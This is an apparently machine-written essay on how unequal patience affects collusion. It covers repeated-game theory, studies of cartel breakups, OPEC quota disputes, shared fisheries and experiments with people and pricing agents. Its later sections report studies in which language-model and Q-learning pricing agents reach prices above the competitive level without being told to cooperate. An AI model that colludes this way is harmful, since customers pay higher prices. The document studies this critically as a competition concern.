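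The mildly patient firm is the one with a reason to fake patience. Suppose its discount factor is 0.45 and its partner expects it to collude in every period. Starting in an ordinary period, cooperating until the first boom and then cheating is worth 1.85 to the firm, compared with 1.57 for colluding only in ordinary periods. The firm reveals its impatience by cheating in the boom, when cheating is worth 2 and continuing to cooperate would be worth 1.82.

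Parilina and Tampieri assume that impatient firms defect from the start. But with these payoffs, a firm with a discount factor of 0.3 would also gain by waiting for a boom if it was sure its partner would cooperate. Waiting would be worth 1.49, compared with 1.4 for cheating at once. Impatient firms may therefore fake patience more often than the model implies.

Firms are more tempted to fake patience when they expect their partner to be patient. In an ordinary first period in which only patient firms cooperate, a mildly patient firm that imitates them loses 0.3 if its partner competes, but gains about 0.45 compared with cheating at once if its partner is patient. Imitation is worthwhile if the chance of a patient partner is above roughly 40%. If the chance is between 3% and roughly 40%, patient firms can recognise each other by their first move and then collude in every period.

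Above that level, cooperating no longer shows that a firm is patient. When firms have only one period to learn, they then collude only in ordinary periods, and only if each believes there is at least a 63% chance that its partner is patient or mildly patient. Greater confidence in a partner's patience can therefore reduce collusion.

This result depends partly on Parilina and Tampieri's rule that a firm colludes only in ordinary periods if it cannot tell whether its partner is patient or mildly patient. They call such restrictions discretionary but expect other rules to give similar results. That is doubtful for very patient firms. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.9, colluding only in ordinary periods is worth 7.3. Trying to collude in every period is worth 10 with a patient partner and about 2.5 with one that is only pretending to be patient. The firm would therefore do better to try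 colluding in every period if it was at least 64% sure that its partner was patient.

If firms have more time to learn, faking may only delay collusion. Parilina and Tampieri describe an equilibrium in which a mildly patient firm imitates a patient one in the first period and reveals itself in the second. The two then collude in ordinary periods. If the mildly patient firm kept imitating until a boom, its partner would find out after a little over three periods on average. When the game starts in a boom, patient firms can identify each other at once, even if each initially thought there was only a 3% chance that the other was patient.

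### Strategies that do not need exact knowledge

Some agreements work without exact knowledge of anyone's patience. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, study strategies that are optimal for all discount factors above some level, even when players' discount factors differ. For example, grim trigger in the original prisoner's dilemma works for any two players with discount factors of at least 0.5, so neither needs to know whether the other's is 0.6 or 0.95. Such strategies also suit members that are groups, such as firms or governments, because everyone in the group who is patient enough can support the same strategy.

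Members who see each other's actions lose little by limiting themselves to these strategies. Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. Under a technical condition, patient enough members can sustain any feasible payoffs above a modified minmax payoff, which in some games is higher than the ordinary one. The theorem uses a common discount factor to value payoffs, so it does not cover the gains from trading payoffs over time.

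The minmax payoff can be higher because some of the harshest punishments require the punisher to choose at random between two actions, one of which gives it a lower payoff. It will randomize only if later rewards exactly make up the difference. Suppose one action gives the punisher 1 less today. The reward next period must then be 1.25 if its discount factor is 0.8, but 1.11 if it is 0.9. If a punisher with a discount factor of 0.9 were promised 1.25, it would always choose that action, and the target could exploit this. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that no schedule of rewards can exactly make up the difference for a whole range of discount factors. In one of their games, the lowest payoff the punisher can impose is therefore 0.75 instead of 0.5.

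Members lose more from not knowing each other's patience if they also cannot see each other's actions. In another example, two firms in a prisoner's dilemma see only whether the market price is high. The chance of a high price is 90% if both cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both do. A single defection is therefore hard to detect, and very patient firms that share equally can average at most 1 each without randomising. If they sometimes defect at random, the other firm's defections become easier to detect, and their average rises to about 1.04. They need to know the discount factors precisely to get this extra gain.

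The loss is greatest when each member sees only its own private signal, as may happen when pricing agents have unequal access to price data. Cavounidis and colleagues show that if the firms' signals are independent given their actions, permanent defection is the only outcome in the prisoner's dilemma that does not depend on exact discount factors. They cite a folk theorem by Matsushima showing that players who know the discount factors can do better with such signals.

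### What to do about an impatient member

These strategies do not help with a member who is plainly impatient. They are optimal only when discount factors are above some threshold, and Cavounidis and colleagues note that it must be common knowledge that every member is above it. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a player with a discount factor of 0.3 would still defect against grim trigger. The strategies also do not help in Maor's examples, where players are unsure whether the others meet the threshold.

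Firms can still keep an impatient member in the agreement by giving it a larger share of the market, and approximate discount factors may be enough to set the shares. If two firms estimate their discount factors at 0.3 and 0.8, they can give the impatient firm 75% of the market and the patient one 25%. The agreement then holds as long as the true values are at least 0.25 and 0.75. The margin is narrow because the firms' minimum shares leave only a tenth of the market to spare. If the patient firm had a discount factor of 0.95, a quarter of the market would be left over, and each estimate could be too high by 0.125. That wider margin protects the firms against honest mistakes, but it also lets a member gain even more by exaggerating its impatience.

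## What cartels and resource agreements show

Neither researchers nor cartel members can observe patience directly. Researchers infer it from signs such as heavy debt or an urgent need for revenue, but these often come with other differences. A firm close to bankruptcy, for example, may be impatient, but it is also hard to punish. To judge whether patience mattered in a real agreement, researchers need to know whether the members differed in patience, whether they could shift shares, and what ended the agreement.

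### How 81 cartels broke up

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2011) examines 81 international cartels that US or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and the longest lasted 29.

| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action without a member's amnesty application | 49 | 7.8 |
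| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Growth of firms outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Levenstein and Suslow estimated how a cartel's features and circumstances change its hazard rate, the probability that it breaks up in a given year if it has survived until then. A hazard ratio of 2 means twice the risk. They made separate estimates for breakup by antitrust intervention and by "natural death". They counted amnesty applications as natural deaths because a firm that turns itself in has decided the cartel is no longer worth keeping. Shell, for example, applied for leniency in the European wax cartel a month after members failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg.

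The study measured impatience by dividing each firm's yearly earnings before interest and depreciation by its interest payments. A firm with a ratio below 1 did not earn enough to cover its interest. Since the member with the most reason to cheat may decide a cartel's fate, the study used the lowest ratio among each cartel's members in each year. This lowest ratio was below 1 in only about 4% of observations.

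| Feature or circumstance | Hazard ratio for natural death |
|---|---|
| A member could not cover its interest payments | 3.4 |
| Members punished cheating | 3.5 |
| Members had a compensation scheme | 0.17 |
| A trade association helped to run the cartel | 0.23 |
| The US Treasury bill rate was one percentage point higher | 0.96 |

About 5% of the cartels died naturally in an average year. For a cartel with that risk, having a member in distress would raise the risk to about 16%, while a compensation scheme would lower it to about 1%. The effect of the Treasury bill rate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the estimate for punishment was less certain than those for distress and compensation.

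The result for distress supports the view that one impatient member can break an agreement. But the number of members had no significant effect, even though each additional member is another that might be impatient enough to break it.

Levenstein and Suslow suggest that firms that react to short-term changes in market interest rates may be too short-sighted to collude. But their later study, *Price Fixing Hits Home*, finds that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high, based on over 500 cartels that the US Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The later study may be the better test, because it covers more cartels and corrects interest rates for inflation. At an interest rate of 8% and inflation of 6%, a firm that waits a year for its money gives up only about 2% in purchasing power.

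### Why distress is more than impatience

A firm that cannot pay its interest needs cash now, but it may also expect to leave the market soon, which lowers its effective discount factor even if its owners are just as patient. Its rivals may stop colluding and start a price war to drive it out. Levenstein and Suslow mention both possibilities, but their measure cannot separate them from a change in patience.

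The breakup of a cartel may also cause financial distress, since prices fall as a cartel fails and its weakest member may no longer earn enough to cover its interest. A slump in the industry could also cause both the distress and the breakup. Some of the study's estimates control for general business conditions and give similar results for distress, but none control for demand in each cartel's own market.

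The compensation schemes are evidence that transfers help cartels last, but not that they keep impatient members in. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. This returned members to their agreed shares instead of shifting shares to members that needed money. A third of the cartels Levenstein and Suslow studied had a compensation scheme at some point. Long-lived cartels had more time to adopt one, so the estimated benefit may be too large.

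Threats may still be useful despite the result for punishment. Nearly all the cartels relied on a threat of retaliation, but only 19% carried one out. An effective threat rarely has to be carried out, so punishment often indicates that members disagree about the terms. In a cartel of pipe producers, the leader, ABB, reacted angrily when a smaller firm refused its proposed terms. Prices in major markets fell by 20%, but the members kept meeting.

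Some cartels failed because producers outside them grew. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel's members gave up the agreement. Greater patience would not have helped the members much, since they could not punish firms that had never joined.

The sample contains only cartels that the authorities caught, so it may miss those that collapsed within months and those that ran smoothly for decades. *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* (Feinberg, Husted and Waskiewicz, 2017) adds that the theory concerns tacit collusion, whereas prosecutors mostly find firms that have talked to each other.

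### Oil producers that need money now

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a cartel of states that limits output to support oil prices. Levenstein and Suslow left OPEC out because governments also pursue economic stability at home and political influence abroad. Pindyck (1978), in *Some Long-Term Problems in OPEC Oil Pricing*, held that most cartels set prices much as economic models predict, regardless of politics.

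*Pricing policies for a two-part exhaustible resource cartel* (Hnyilicza and Pindyck, 1976) models OPEC as two blocs. The "spenders" need a lot of cash, while the "savers" need little immediately and have a lower discount rate. The blocs choose a pricing plan through the Nash bargaining solution. The paper solves the problem twice, first with the blocs free to choose their shares of output and then with shares fixed at historical values.

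Suppose each bloc owns 10 units of oil, and together they sell one unit a year at a constant profit of 1. Spenders discount at 10% a year and savers at 2%.

| Plan | Value to spenders | Value to savers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for 20 years | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Spenders sell for 10 years, then savers for 10 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Spenders sell for 7 years, then savers for 13 | 5.4 | 10.1 |

Letting the spenders sell first helps them a great deal but leaves the savers somewhat worse off, so the spenders have to give up part of their oil in return. If equal shares are the alternative to a deal, the last row shows the Nash solution among plans of this kind, counted in whole years. Both blocs gain, though the spenders sell only 7 of their 10 units.

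This trade is safer than the loans described earlier in one respect, because the spenders cannot flood the market with oil they have already sold. But they still own the 3 units they promised not to sell, and after the seventh year they have a strong incentive to sell them. If shares are fixed, the blocs cannot make this trade. They can bargain only over the price, and so over how fast everyone pumps.

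OPEC+, a wider alliance that includes Russia, now bases quotas on members' production capacity instead, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). The formula does not include a country's need for cash, though that need does come up in arguments about the formula.

### Why the United Arab Emirates left

The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after almost 60 years as a member. The National's *No more quotas* (2026) reports that the country had increased its capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day, while its quota was 3.4 million.

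In a statement carried in Rigzone's *UAE Withdraws from OPEC, OPEC+*, the UAE's energy ministry attributed the country's exit from OPEC to the national interest and a review of its production policy and "current and future capabilities". It also said the country would raise output gradually. The energy minister denied that the decision was aimed at other members, saying it had "nothing to do with any of our brothers or friends", according to NewsGhana's *UAE Quits OPEC After Nearly Six Decades in Historic Energy Shift*.

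These reasons suggest unequal growth more than impatience. In Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie says the UAE can balance its budget at a much lower oil price than its peers, so it can better withstand a period of low prices. The UAE was therefore not the member most urgently in need of cash when it left.

Selling 4.85 million barrels instead of 3.4 million raises revenue unless the price falls by more than 30%. If the remaining members could not push the price down that far and keep it there, they had no threat that would keep the UAE in the agreement, whatever its discount factor. This calculation leaves out production costs and the fact that a barrel sold today cannot be sold later. The second omission matters more for a patient country, because it puts more value on oil it leaves in the ground.

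War also made it easier for the UAE to leave. Iran, another OPEC member, had attacked the UAE and blockaded the Strait of Hormuz, through which Gulf producers export much of their oil. The UAE's output fell by 45% in March. With so much of the region's oil unable to reach buyers, the UAE's exit barely moved the market, and the other Gulf producers could hardly have punished it by pumping more. Neil Quilliam of the think tank Chatham House told The National that the exit was more about "timing than intent". Relations with Saudi Arabia had also been getting worse, so the quota may not have been the only reason for leaving.

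### Why Iraq wanted more

Iraq is closer to Hnyilicza and Pindyck's spenders. In June 2026, The News International's *OPEC faces new turmoil as Iraq considers exit over oil quotas* reported that a financial crisis, worsened by the Iran war, had left Iraq urgently needing a larger quota. Iraq's oil minister said the country "deserves higher production quotas" to pay for infrastructure and development, according to 1news.az's *Iraq may suspend its OPEC membership*.

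In November, an independent review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considered this too low and wanted a ceiling of 5.9 million. A senior Iraqi official told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had refused and that other members did not face the same economic pressures, according to Business Standard's *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership over production quota clash*. The article adds that Angola had also quit after a clash over its quota.

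Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that Iraq's objections held up the review and that OPEC+ failed to settle its output policy for 2027. The next day, three people told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its OPEC membership or leaving. Iraq's oil ministry denied this and called its position on the review "purely technical" (Khaleej Times, *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, dispute with Saudi Arabia*, 2026).

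OPEC+ extended the existing quotas for three months and put off the decision on later output until June 2027. The delay may have done little harm, because the 17 countries with quotas were expected to produce well below their combined target. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects them to produce about 32.3 million barrels a day in early 2027, against a target of 34.45 million, according to Trend's *Global oil market faces potential 3.8-mb/d surplus in early 2027*. Iraq produced only about 4.49 million barrels a day in October, according to Yeni Şafak's *Iraq denies plans to leave or suspend OPEC membership*. The dispute was therefore mainly about what Iraq could sell later.

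The case only partly fits the theory of moving shares. A member that said it needed money asked for a larger share, and the cartel's leading member reportedly refused. One reason to refuse is that any government can claim to need money. Capacity is easier to verify because consultants can inspect oil fields, but quotas based on capacity also give members a reason to build more, as the UAE did.

### Two countries and one fish stock

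A fish left in the sea is an investment, so countries that share a stock may disagree about how much to catch even if they agree on how to divide the catch. In his 1979 paper *The Optimal Management of Transboundary Renewable Resources*, the economist Gordon Munro analysed this problem for two countries that make a binding agreement to manage a stock jointly but discount the future at different rates.

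Suppose a stock of x thousand tonnes of fish grows by 0.5x(1 − x/100) thousand tonnes a year, the price of fish is constant and fishing costs nothing. Leaving one more tonne in the sea adds 0.5 − x/100 tonnes to yearly growth. A country should let the stock grow until this return falls to its discount rate. A country with a discount rate of 2% therefore wants a stock of 48,000 tonnes, while one with a rate of 12% wants 38,000 tonnes.

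Without side payments, the countries have to compromise on the stock. If they split the catch equally and give equal weight to the present value of each country's catch, the compromise changes over time.

| Years from the start | Joint discount rate | Target stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 43.0 |
| 10 | 4.7% | 45.3 |
| 25 | 2.8% | 47.2 |
| 50 | 2.1% | 47.9 |

The impatient country's wishes count most in the early years, and the patient country's wishes count most in the long run. A merged agent's weights must shift in the same way for it to stick to its plans. If the two governments reset to equal weights every year, the joint rate would stay at 7% and the stock at 43.

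With side payments, the countries can follow the patient country's plan from the start. Suppose the stock is already at 48. Keeping it there gives each country a catch of 6.24 a year, while fishing it down to 38 gives each an extra 5 at once and 5.89 a year afterwards.

| | Value of keeping 48 | Value of fishing down to 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient country (2%) | 312 | 299.5 |
| Impatient country (12%) | 52 | 54.1 |

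The impatient country would gain only 2.1 from fishing the stock down, while the patient country would lose 12.5. If the patient country makes a single upfront payment between those amounts to the impatient one, both are better off with a stock of 48. The patient country could also buy the other out and manage the stock alone. It values the impatient country's half of the catch at 312, while the impatient country values it at about 54.

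The payment has to come early, however. If the patient country instead offered a constant sum every year, the impatient one would want at least 0.25 a year, which is also the most the patient one would pay. The whole gain in this example therefore comes from paying the impatient country up front. Munro's binding agreement makes this safe, but without one, the impatient country could take the payment and fish the stock down anyway.

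Kaitala and Pohjola, in *Optimal Recovery of a Shared Resource Stock*, find that countries can sustain efficient buyout agreements by threatening to return to uncoordinated fishing after a breach. But the threat deters an impatient country only if uncoordinated fishing would hurt it soon, and a large stock may take years to collapse.

The effect of different discount rates is hard to isolate in actual fishing disputes, such as Canada's with the European Union over turbot and with the United States over salmon. The countries may also differ in their fishing costs, and one with high costs may want a larger stock simply because fish are then easier to catch.

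### Who cuts emissions first

Climate agreements raise a similar problem over longer periods. Suppose two countries agree on a limit for their combined emissions over the century, and one discounts at 3% a year and the other at 7%. The second country gains more from postponing expensive cuts. If the countries cannot lend to each other, an efficient plan lets the cost of the last tonne cut rise by 3% a year in the patient country and by 7% in the impatient one.

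If these costs start at $60 a tonne in the patient country and $30 in the impatient one, they meet after about 18 years. After 30 years they are about $146 and $228, respectively. A single carbon price for both countries would rule out this trade.

The patient country has in effect made the impatient country a loan by accepting the more expensive cuts first. For the agreement to hold, the impatient country must be willing to make its own expensive cuts two or three decades later, probably under a government that did not negotiate the deal. If both could borrow at the same interest rate, they could use one carbon price, and the impatient country could borrow money instead of postponing its cuts.

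## What experiments with people and software agents show

In a laboratory, researchers can set players' discount factors instead of guessing them from debts or budgets. Agranov and colleagues did this with pairs of people, and knew of no earlier repeated-game experiment in which players openly differed in patience. Several experiments with software agents followed in 2026, but only one of those described below gives members of the same group different discount factors.

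### People who trade payoffs over time

In Agranov and colleagues' game, both players want to coordinate, but they prefer different ways of doing it. The table lists the first player's points first.

| | Second player chooses red | Second player chooses blue |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses green | 1, 6 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses purple | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |

Like Tingley, the researchers set discount factors through the chance of continuing, but they gave each player a separate chance, so one player's points could stop counting while the other's continued. A player with a discount factor of 0.3 had a 30% chance after each round that their points would keep counting. Pairs played in blocks of 12 rounds and learned only at the end of each block which rounds had counted.

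The 204 participants each played ten of these repeated games, with a random new partner each time. Partners could chat freely before each game but not during it. The next table shows how pairs behaved in the last five games. "Traded" means that one player got 6 points in each of the first few rounds and the other got 6 in every later round.

| Discount factors | Participants | Took turns | Traded | Did something else |
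|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 42 | 53% | 19% | 28% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 46 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 56 | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.3 and 0.9 | 60 | 1% | 93% | 6% |

When an impatient player (discount factor 0.3) was paired with a patient one (0.9), they nearly always found the trade that theory recommends, in which the impatient player gets the 6-point payoff in the early rounds and the patient player gets it from then on. If they switched after two rounds, the impatient player could expect 7.9 points and the patient player 50.5. If they took turns instead, starting with the impatient player, they could expect 6.9 and 33.7.

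A length of two rounds also maximises the sum of the players' average payoffs, but 69% of these pairs agreed on three rounds and only 30% on two. The third round added 0.45 to the impatient player's expected points and took 4.05 from the patient player's. Fairness does not seem to explain this concession, since fewer than 5% of participants in this treatment mentioned it when they described their choices. They may have misjudged how quickly the impatient player's points stopped mattering.

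A small difference in patience also helped by giving players a way to decide who should go first. When both players have a discount factor of 0.3 and take turns, the one who starts with the 6 can expect 6.9 points and the other only 3.1. At 0.9, they can expect 36.3 and 33.7, so going first matters less. When both players had a factor of 0.3, 10% of conversations ended without an agreement. When one had 0.3 and the other 0.4, fewer than 1% did, and 85% of the pairs that agreed on simple turn-taking let the less patient player go first.

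Coordination also failed less often in the first round among pairs with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.4 than among pairs with two factors of 0.3. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 4% of the time. Part of the improvement may come from greater patience, because the unequal pairs had a higher average discount factor (0.35 rather than 0.3) and more patient players have less reason to fight over the first round. After a successful first round, the unequal pairs did no better than the equal ones.

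The evidence for large differences is stronger because greater average patience cannot explain it. Pairs with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9, which average only 0.6, coordinated at least as well as pairs in which both players had 0.9.

### Why this game leaves out the temptation to defect

A player in this game cannot gain immediately by breaking the plan, as they could in a prisoner's dilemma. If a player due 1 point holds out for 6 while the other follows the plan, the player holding out gets 0. Both ways of coordinating are therefore equilibria even in a single round, and any sequence of them is an equilibrium of the repeated game, whatever the players' discount factors.

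This makes the game a clean test of trade over time. If a pair fails to trade, it must be because the players did not see the gain, could not agree on a plan or did not trust each other to follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, they might understand the trade and still reject it because the borrower would gain by cheating.

Because of the same feature, the experiment provides little evidence about whether an impatient borrower would repay. In the turnpike example, player 1 had to accept 5 per period after thirteen periods of 9, although it could have taken 9 once more by defecting. In Agranov and colleagues' game, the impatient player only has to accept 1 rather than 0.

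Repayment also cost the impatient player very little money. For a player with a discount factor of 0.3, points earned in the fourth round had only a 2.7% chance of counting. Participants earned $7.50 per 100 points, so getting 6 points instead of 1 in that round would have been worth about one cent on average. By contrast, a firm with the same discount factor would value its fourth-period profit in full once that period arrived.

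None of the pairs with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.9 that agreed on a trade broke the agreement. When both players were impatient, with factors of 0.3 and 0.3 or 0.3 and 0.4, 14 of the pairs that had agreed to take turns had a player who deviated within the first two rounds. In 11 of these pairs, the partner responded in the next round by holding out for their own 6 points.

### Language models that set prices

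Algorithmic collusion occurs when pricing programs reach prices above the competitive level, often without anyone telling them to cooperate. It worries competition authorities because cartel law usually requires an agreement, and these programs may never make one. Calvano and others showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can reach such prices, and Fish and others later found the same for agents controlled by large language models (LLMs). Both studies mostly used identical or nearly identical agents.

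*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tests what happens when the agents differ. In the main experiments, two sellers each use DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-source reasoning model, to set a price in every period. Each seller's prompt contains an instruction to maximise its discounted profits, its discount factor, its unit cost of 1, its previous plan, and up to 100 rounds of market history showing its own prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. The model returns a price, a rationale and a plan for later rounds.

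The prompt does not reveal how customers respond to prices. Seller 1's share of the customers is

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. A seller who undercuts its rival gains customers but does not take the whole market, unlike the cartel firms in the earlier examples. The competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92.

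The researchers ran each condition ten times. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row, or after 1,000 periods. They then repeated the main conditions five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the table, a patient seller has a discount factor of 0.95 and a myopic one has 0.

| Sellers | DeepSeek price | Compared with 1.47 | GPT-5-mini price | Compared with 1.47 |
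|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | +22% | 2.31 | +57% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | +10% | 2.00 | +36% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | about 0% | 1.05 | −29% |

In a typical run of the mixed DeepSeek pair, the patient seller settled on a price of about 1.65 and the myopic one on about 1.60. By the demand formula, the patient seller earns a profit of 0.26 per period at those prices and the myopic one earns 0.30. Both profits are higher than the 0.22 each seller would earn under competition, but the patient seller would have earned 0.33 with an equally patient partner.

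The researchers also varied other features while keeping both sellers patient. When one seller could not see its rival's past prices, the price was only 7% above the competitive level with DeepSeek but still 42% above it with GPT-5-mini. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly affected the price, which was 21% above the competitive level, but the sellers took 458 rounds on average to settle instead of 195. The larger model mostly kept its price steady, and the smaller one gradually followed it.

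Adding sellers reduced the markup over the competitive price by less than the published percentages imply. Prices were 2.00 with three patient sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, which the study reports as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price. Those percentages all use the competitive price for two sellers, but under the study's demand formula the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against these lower prices, the markups are about 46%, 23% and 15%. The five sellers never settled on a common price, but they still priced above the competitive level.

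### Did the difference in patience lower the price?

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concludes that "diversity in strategic horizons itself disrupts coordination". Its experiments cannot establish this, because replacing one of two patient sellers with a myopic one also lowers the average discount factor from 0.95 to 0.475, which could itself explain the lower price.

A pair in which both sellers have a discount factor of 0.475 would distinguish between the two explanations. If they charged about 1.80, the difference in patience would account for the mixed pair's lower price, whereas if they charged about 1.62, the lower average discount factor would be enough to explain it. The study includes no such pair in its main experiments or appendix, and reports results only for discount factors of 0.95 and 0.

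Theory predicts that the difference in discount factors matters in this market. At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.337 per period. A seller that undercuts at the best price earns 0.412 once, then 0.223 per period under competition. Under grim trigger, the critical discount factor for the monopoly price is therefore (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. Two sellers with discount factors of 0.475 could sustain the monopoly price, while a seller with a discount factor of 0 would undercut any price above the competitive one.

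By the same reasoning, the mixed pair should have charged 1.47, the same as the two myopic sellers, but it charged 10% more. It cooperated less than two patient sellers, which fits the weakest-member argument, but more than that argument predicts.

Without the missing pair, the best available comparison is the midpoint between the prices of the two pairs with equal patience. The mixed pair would charge this midpoint if each seller's patience raised the price by a fixed amount regardless of its partner. DeepSeek's mixed pair charged about two cents less than its midpoint of 1.64, so the difference in patience itself probably lowered the price very little. GPT-5-mini's mixed pair charged 2.00, compared with a midpoint of 1.68, so the difference may even have raised the price. This comparison is only a rough guide, because prices need not rise in proportion to patience.

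Measured by profits rather than by price, the mixed pair of GPT-5-mini sellers colluded more successfully than the two patient sellers. The patient sellers' price of 2.31 was above the monopoly price, and each earned about 0.24 per period, barely more than under competition. The mixed pair charged 2.00 on average and earned about 0.33 each, close to the monopoly profit. Customers were also better off with the mixed pair.

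The study suggests that differences in sellers' time horizons may protect customers, and that merger reviewers should consider whether a deal would make firms' pricing objectives more alike. The results support this only when the alternative to a mixed pair is two patient sellers. In both sets of experiments, prices were even lower when both sellers were myopic, although their time horizons were then the same.

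### When patience is only an instruction

The sellers' discount factor in this study was a number in a prompt, and no later reward depended on whether they followed it. The results therefore show how a model responds to an instruction to be patient or impatient, which may differ from how an impatient firm would behave.

Two DeepSeek sellers instructed to be myopic charged the competitive price, roughly as theory predicts. The myopic GPT-5-mini sellers charged 1.05, just above their unit cost, and earned about 0.02 per period, a tenth of what they would have earned at the competitive price. Either one could have more than tripled its immediate profit by raising its own price to about 1.33, as a seller that cared only about the current period would have done. The instruction seems to have encouraged price-cutting instead.

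Other wording in the prompt had an equally large effect. Telling two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, without saying how, lowered the price from 2.31 to 1.04, almost exactly what the myopic sellers charged. Changing the discount factor in a prompt may therefore also change how a model interprets its task, and different models may interpret the same prompt differently.

### Experiments in which all members are equally patient

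Three other studies of cooperation among software agents over time give every member of a group the same discount factor, so they cannot show how unequal patience affects cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies LLM agents that gossip about one another. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) and *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) study programs that learn by trial and error.

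| Study | Participants | Discount factors | Do members differ in patience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and colleagues | People | 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 | Yes |
| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | LLM agents | 0 and 0.95 | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLM agents | Several, with 0.99 as the default | No |
| Meylahn and Schäfer | Q-learners | 0.55 to 0.85 | No |
| Arslan and colleagues | Mainly Q-learners | 0.95 | No |

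In the main game of Zhu and colleagues' study, one agent can pay a cost c to give another a larger benefit b. No two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't repay its donor. But the recipient can send a public message about what the donor did, and later partners can refuse to help agents with a bad reputation. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium if the agents' shared discount factor is at least c/b. Without messages, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect.

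In an experiment with eight language models, the four classed as reasoning models never cooperated without gossip. With gossip and a discount factor of 0.99, they cooperated in 69% to 100% of rounds. Some of the four chat models cooperated even when they had no reason to. GPT-4o mini, for example, cooperated in 36% of rounds without gossip.

Cooperation generally rose with the discount factor, most clearly in the reasoning models, which often mentioned the factor when explaining their choices. This trend is better evidence that a model can respond to stated patience than a comparison of two extreme values, though here too the models were only told how patient to be. A further experiment could mix patient and impatient agents. Gossip might then help patient agents recognise and avoid impatient ones, but it might also give a bad reputation to an agent that defects only because it expects its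 partner to defect.

### How much patience do learning programs need?

In Q-learning, a program keeps a table of the estimated gain from each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest value, sometimes tries one at random, and then adjusts the table to reflect the result. The discount factor sets how much the estimated value of the next situation counts in each adjustment. Patience is therefore part of the program and does not depend on how a language model interprets a prompt.

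Meylahn and Schäfer let two Q-learning programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which each remembers only the previous round. Because the programs never stop experimenting, they keep drifting between cooperation and defection, so the question is which they spend more time on. The main cooperative strategy they learn is "win-stay, lose-shift", under which a player cooperates if both made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise.

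Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperation will take up most of the time if

δ > 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

Here T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating against a defector. The programs choose at random with probability ε. The formula compares how easily a run of bad luck can reverse the programs' estimates under each strategy. Although inexact, it predicted simulation outcomes well across 13,680 combinations of settings.

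These learners need much more patience than players who can commit to grim trigger. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, where T, R, P and S were 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger worked from a discount factor of 0.5. With the same payoffs and ε at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 2 for the learners, so defection should dominate at any discount factor. If mutual cooperation paid 4.5 instead of 3, the learners' threshold would be 0.54, compared with 0.125 for grim trigger. Increasing ε to 0.2 would raise the learners' threshold to 0.71.

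As the discount factor approaches 1, these programs' estimates fluctuate more and the programs take longer to settle into a stable pattern, which is why Meylahn and Schäfer use no discount factor above 0.85. In a pair with unequal discount factors, the more patient program might therefore behave more erratically. This problem does not arise in the repeated-game models in the earlier sections, because their players already know what each action is worth.

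### High prices without punishment

Arslan and colleagues vary how long sellers keep the same rival rather than how patient the sellers are. The sellers face the same kind of customer demand as those in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Each seller has a language model attached, but a Q-learning table sets its price. In one treatment, each seller keeps the same rival for all 8,000 rounds, and in the other, four sellers change rivals at random about every 50 rounds.

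Keeping the same rival raised profits by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35) on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 the monopoly level. The effect was positive in all twenty pairs of runs. It also appeared in 25 further sets of runs with a plain Q-learner and no language model.

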